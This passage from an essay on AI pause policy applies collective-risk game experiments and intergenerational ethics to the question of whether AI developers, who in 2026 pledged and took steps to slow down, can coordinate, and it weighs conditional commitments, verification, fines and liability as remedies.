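With a return of 4 per cent, an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent and η at 1, the present generation should save 97.5 per cent. Raising η to 2 halves that, because it gives less weight to gains for future people, who will be richer. But it also greatly increases what the rich owe the poor today. Someone who lives on $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to save a person who lives on $360 from losing 1 per cent of theirs. Critics object that the model leaves out technological progress, which would lower the required saving. Mogensen replies that a rate well below 97.5 per cent could still seem excessive.

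He finds that letting people give their own interests extra weight would solve the problem only if the weight were absurdly large. A long future could contain so many lives that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by just over a millionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving 100 million lives today. To avoid a duty to die for that reduction, a person would have to value their own life above the lives of more than 100 million strangers. With that weighting, they would have no duty to accept even a 1 per cent risk of death to save a million people for certain.

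Limiting each person to a fair share doesn't help either. With global poverty, each rich person's burden would be small if the others did their part. In Mogensen's model, the burden is enormous even when everyone cooperates, because savings do the most good when later generations also save instead of spending what they inherit.

These results make utilitarianism less plausible to him, partly because the theory would direct help away from people who are now very poor and towards people who may live in the far future.

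This objection is weak against a modest safety budget. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about 0.13 per cent of GDP a year, which hardly anyone would call an extreme demand. The objection is much stronger against a delay of decades. We would admire a sick person who chose to give up a possible cure to protect future generations, but it doesn't follow that the rest of us may make that choice for them.

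### Consent, compensation and votes

Consent would answer many of these objections if each person could accept or refuse the risk individually. Bostrom compares a launch to risky surgery, but a patient can refuse surgery without stopping anyone else from having it. Nobody can launch a superintelligence that endangers only volunteers. If 99.99 per cent of the world agreed to a launch, the other 800,000 people would still face the danger against their will.

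People can be compensated for some burdens. At Jones's price of $100,000 per person for a 1 per cent risk of death, paying every American would cost $33 trillion, slightly more than the country produces in a year. The developers would have to pay before the launch, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Even then, the payment would not satisfy people who would refuse the risk at any price.

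Money can't return lost years to people who die during a delay. But a government that imposes a delay could spend heavily on their diseases, pay for better care, and speed up narrow medical AI that is less dangerous. This would reduce the burden on the people who bear most of it and show them that the government took their loss seriously.

A vote would give a decision more legitimacy than a company's board could, but only among those who can take part. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and a failed American launch would kill the other 96 per cent too. Children and future generations can't vote anywhere. A vote can settle disagreements among those who do take part, but it doesn't prove that the losing side has been treated fairly. A young majority might choose a long delay that harms the old, or a majority that wanted cures might put an unwilling minority in danger.

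Voters could review a delay every year or two and end it if safety work had stalled, but they could not reverse a launch that killed everyone. This is a reason to require broader agreement for a launch than for a short pause, although a pause is just as irreversible for the people who will die during it.

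## Whether societies pay when the loss is uncertain

A sacrifice can be fair and worthwhile and still not happen, because everyone waits for somebody else to make it. No vote binds every company and government that could build superintelligence, the way a national vote binds the losing side. They would have to make the sacrifice voluntarily, for protection they would all share, against a loss that might never come. Researchers have studied small versions of this situation by having students play games for real money.

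### The collective-risk game

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 euros, the players kept whatever they had not paid in, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they risked losing the money they had kept. The chance was 90 per cent for some groups, 50 per cent for others and 10 per cent for the rest, and the players knew which applied to them.

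An equal share of the target is 20 euros, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody pays and the chance of loss is p, each player can expect 40 × (1 − p). Paying is better for everyone when

20 > 40 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above 50 per cent.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Each player's expected money if all pay 20 | Expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
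|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 euros | 4 euros | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 20 euros | 36 euros | 0 of 10 |

The groups in the bottom row had no good reason to reach the target, since paying would have cost them more than the expected loss. The top row is more worrying, because half of those groups missed the target even though reaching it was worth five times as much to them as doing nothing.

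They could fail because the game has two equilibria, situations in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. In one, everybody pays 20 euros. A player who then stops paying makes the group miss the target and can expect 4 euros instead of 20. In the other, nobody pays. One person can put in at most 40 of the 120 euros needed, so a lone contributor would give up money without protecting anyone.

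A player's choice therefore depends on what they expect from the others. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability q that the other five will pay their 100 euros, and that otherwise the group will fail whatever happens. Paying 20 is the better choice if

q > (1 − p) / p.

When the chance of loss is 90 per cent, q has to be only 11 per cent, but when it is 60 per cent, q has to be 67 per cent. People therefore need less trust in each other when the loss is more likely. Even so, half the groups failed at 90 per cent, most of them narrowly. Probably few of the players in those narrow failures had given up on the others. They seem to have paid a little less than their share and hoped that somebody else would make up the difference.

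A 10 per cent risk did not justify paying because each player had to give up half of their money. If the target had been 6 euros, or 1 euro each, paying would have been worthwhile even at a risk of 5 per cent, because keeping 39 euros for certain is worth more than a 95 per cent chance of keeping 40. The failures at low risk are therefore not evidence that people would refuse to pay for a cheap safety programme.

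Later experiments varied the game. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* let players tell one another how they felt and how they thought the game was going. Groups that communicated did better, even when their members came from different cultures. Communication didn't change how determined free riders played, but it made cooperative players less likely to give up when the fund fell behind. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent version and added games in which players started with different amounts, from 20 to 60 euros. The poorer players gave more than their share, so a group can reach its target while dividing the burden unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports that poorer players gave more than their share.

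### Not knowing how much is enough

Players in the collective-risk game know that 120 euros will make them safe, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for superintelligence, whether in researchers, dollars or years of delay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much not knowing the required amount matters.

They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at 1 euro each. Each chip a student bought paid every member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost 15 euros. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and said how many chips they meant to buy themselves, but neither statement was binding.

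Other groups played without knowing the exact loss, the exact threshold, or both. They were told only that the loss would be between 10 and 20 euros, or that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. A computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had paid.

| What the group did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought |
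|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing was missing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Not knowing the size of the loss did no harm, but not knowing the threshold made the students propose more, pledge more and then buy about half as many chips. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, only one person bought fewer. When they didn't know it, at least three-quarters bought fewer than they had pledged.

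The incentives explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone plans to buy 15 chips. A student who doesn't buy the five expensive ones saves 5 euros but makes everyone, including themselves, lose 15. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement".

If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only a percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student who buys it. With the 5 cents that every chip pays, the buyer gets back 20 cents on an expensive chip that costs a euro, while the whole group gets back 2 euros. If all ten students bought every chip available, each would finish with 30 euros instead of 16, but each of them does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. The known threshold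 had turned it into a coordination problem, in which people want to do their part as long as the rest do theirs.

A little uncertainty does no damage. At these prices, the last expensive chip is worth buying only if the possible thresholds span no more than about 16 chips, for example from 142 to 158. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* describes a similar dividing line between cases where cooperation should succeed and cases where it should fail, and reports that real players' behaviour changed sharply around it. Any honest estimate of the work alignment requires would have a range much too wide to fall within such a limit. Researchers disagree about whether alignment needs a few more years or several decades, and some doubt that it can be done at all.

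The same difficulty arises if there is no threshold and safety improves steadily with effort. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) shows that the shape of the risk curve strongly affects whether cooperation is possible. Suppose the risk in the 40-euro game instead fell steadily from 90 per cent to zero as the fund grew from 0 to 120 euros. Self-interested players would each pay in less than 4 euros, leaving a 73 per cent chance of disaster, and would expect to finish with about 10 euros. If they all paid 20, they would each keep 20 for certain.

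The students behaved slightly better than pure self-interest predicts. When the threshold was unknown, 30 per cent bought no chips, but 36 per cent bought exactly ten, their entire cheap supply. Another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg suggests that people do more when they fear an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage, though still too little. Cooperation suffers most when players don't know how likely the different thresholds are, but groups cope better if some members show early that they are willing to pay and the burden is shared equally.

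These results suggest that people could cooperate to prevent a misaligned superintelligence even if they disagreed about whether it would kill millions or everyone, since either loss is plainly large. Cooperation is much more sensitive to disagreement about whether there will be a loss at all, as the low-risk groups in the first experiment showed, and about how much caution is needed to prevent it.

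### From students to companies and governments

Barrett and Dannenberg thought their results matched what had happened in climate negotiations. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments agreed that warming should stay below 2 degrees, then pledged cuts that were almost certainly too small to achieve this. The students were not told that the game was about the climate, so they were not imitating their governments. But one resemblance is weak evidence, and the success rates of ten-person groups in a computer laboratory cannot be applied elsewhere, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their size.

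The real problem is harder than the students' game in several ways. A student who keeps a euro gains only that euro, while a developer that goes on training when its rivals stop may win most of the market. Students who pay extra can make up for one who doesn't, but careful developers can't make up for a careless one where safety depends on the weakest link. No new players could enter the students' game halfway through. The students also had no reason to doubt the danger existed, since the experimenters had created it.

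Other differences help, since only a few companies can train the most advanced models, they watch one another closely, and they deal with one another repeatedly. Hurlstone's review of these experiments lists the prospect of reward or punishment through reputation among the influences on whether groups avoid a catastrophe. Amodei claims to have seen reputation influence AI companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

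In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but thinks the drawbacks of the overall strategy outweigh its benefits. A company that has to stay near the front to influence its rivals also encourages them to go faster, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

Unlike students and companies, states can punish those who refuse to cooperate. The Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than complying, so the rest had a reason to join even without knowing exactly how much damage the ozone layer could withstand.

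### What developers gave up in 2026

We can roughly compare the events of 2026 with the students' behavior, as long as we count what people gave up separately from what they said they would give up.

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that promise, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its position is like that of a player in the game who won't pay for fear that the others will keep their money.

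In July, employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing it required little sacrifice beyond some risk to a person's standing at work.

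By August, several developers had become more cautious. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver slows down and no one may overtake. He called the comparison imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI gives no figure for how far the pauses set it back against competitors.

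On 12 September, Amodei called for slowing AI development enough to gain "an extra year or two". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed. Nvidia sells equipment that a slowdown would leave unsold, so Huang has an interest in the outcome, as do the developers.

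President Trump refused to slow AI down. At the end of September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says encourages the kind of outside evaluation he had proposed. The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking any law.

The clearest sacrifice was Anthropic's decision, announced on 30 November, to delay pre-training by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research into greater capabilities. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a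 proponer frenar el ritmo*, the delay was not a response to any safety incident.

Sorting these steps by cost gives a less impressive picture than the headlines did:

| Step | Cost already borne | Cost promised, proposed or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Almost none | Tools for a later slowdown |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Lost training time, of unknown value | None |
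| Amodei's first essay, September | Access for outside evaluators, which has since begun | One or two years, if others slow down too |
| White House accord, September | No cost that a court could enforce | Internal controls and outside checks |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Postponed training and reassigned staff | A longer delay if safety work is not ready by January |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November | Publication of a sensitive measure of its progress | A limit on how capable superintelligence becomes |

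Six weeks is between 6 and 12 per cent of the year or two that Amodei wants. The actual delay may be shorter, because Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The cost to investors is also unclear. UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. They had other reasons to rise, including a favourable broker's report, but shareholders evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. The article also cites the editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown could suit the developers because each new generation of models costs so much more than the last. If he is right, what looks like a sacrifice by the developers is partly a way to save money.

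The pattern resembles that in the groups with an unknown threshold, where people proposed a great deal, pledged slightly less and paid much less. Developers have mostly taken inexpensive measures, such as using evaluators and transferring staff, and only a few expensive ones. Still, several spent something when no law required it. Purely selfish players would have paid nothing, though a company may also act cautiously to please its staff, customers or a regulator.

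A company can sacrifice less than it says the industry should without acting in bad faith. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research, while Amodei would like the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a much more capable model to build the next one. Someone who would accept a longer wait if everyone had to is behaving consistently. But outsiders can't distinguish that person from one who calls for a law because they expect it to fail. By early December, both companies' plans for binding the whole industry were still proposals.

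### Changing the incentives

The simplest remedy is a conditional commitment, in which each party promises to pay if enough others do. In the game with 40 euros and a 90 per cent risk, suppose each of the six players can sign a contract to pay 20 euros that takes effect only if all six sign. A player risks nothing by signing, because the contract lapses if anyone refuses. If everyone signs, each player keeps 20 euros instead of an expected 4.

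A contract of this kind can even rescue the game with an unknown threshold, but the number of signatures required is crucial. Suppose signing means buying all 20 chips, and nobody buys any if the contract fails:

| The contract takes effect if | A student who signs when all the others do expects | A student who refuses when all the others sign expects |
|---|---|---|
| All ten sign | 30 euros | 16 euros |
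| At least nine sign | 30 euros | 37 euros |

Everyone has a reason to sign if the contract needs all ten signatures. If nine are enough, each student would rather not sign, since the others' chips protect them almost as well. But requiring everyone to sign lets one person who doubts the danger block the agreement. Zuckerberg and Huang are not persuaded of the danger from AI, so an agreement that had to include every company with influence over the technology might never begin.

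China is the hardest case for an American agreement to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American companies did so, Chinese ones would be less likely to overtake them than people usually fear. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back their releases for six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less new material to copy. Limiting the computing power that American companies use would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. If these estimates are roughly right, the United States could begin without waiting for China. The estimates depend on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies, which is difficult to measure from outside.

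Competitors that agree to slow down together may also be breaking the law. UA.News points out that regulators could treat such a deal as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. For this reason, among others, Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support.

A promise that depends on what others do is useful only if everyone can see what they are doing. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. They could check whether a training run had actually stopped, which a company's own announcement can't prove.

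Whether such checks are enough depends on the game. If every developer would gladly slow down as long as its rivals did, verification solves the problem, because it removes the fear of being the only one. If each would prefer to race while the others slow down, verification merely tells them that they have been cheated. There has to be a penalty too. When a company would gain G by cheating and has a probability d of being caught, a fine F deters it only if

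d × F > G.

A company with an even chance of escaping detection must therefore expect a fine more than twice as large as its gain.

Penalties also let people use an agreed threshold when they don't know the natural one. In the game with chips, suppose the students set a target of 20 chips each and fine anyone who falls short. Leaving out an expensive chip saves a student 1 euro and costs them 20 cents in lost protection and payments, so a reliable fine of a little over 80 cents for each missing chip is enough to make them buy it. Whoever collects the fines can do so by counting chips, without knowing where the danger begins. If the agreed target is too low, the students will meet it and may still suffer the loss, but not because each was waiting for the others.

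Both November proposals rely on agreed thresholds. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability levels, set by a qualified agency, without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each level, and suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal names neither a verifier nor a penalty. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Until someone settles these matters, OpenAI's thresholds work like the targets that the students proposed to one another.

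Another approach is liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it does to other people. Each expensive chip that a student fails to buy costs the other nine a total of 1.80 euros. A student who had to compensate them would buy the chip even without an agreed target. Amodei wants existing liability to continue alongside new regulation, so that a company couldn't escape a lawsuit merely by showing that it had followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability alone isn't enough.

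Liability is a weak deterrent to heavy-tailed risks because the largest losses can exceed everything a company owns. UA.News puts Anthropic's value when it went public in November at about $1.5 trillion, which would cover 150,000 deaths at $10 million each. Any harm beyond that would cost the company nothing more. Liability therefore gives developers good reason to prevent moderate accidents but hardly any extra reason to prevent the worst ones. Requiring insurance would raise the limit somewhat, but insurers can go bankrupt too. For the largest losses, the penalty has to apply to the dangerous act itself, before anyone knows whether it will cause harm.
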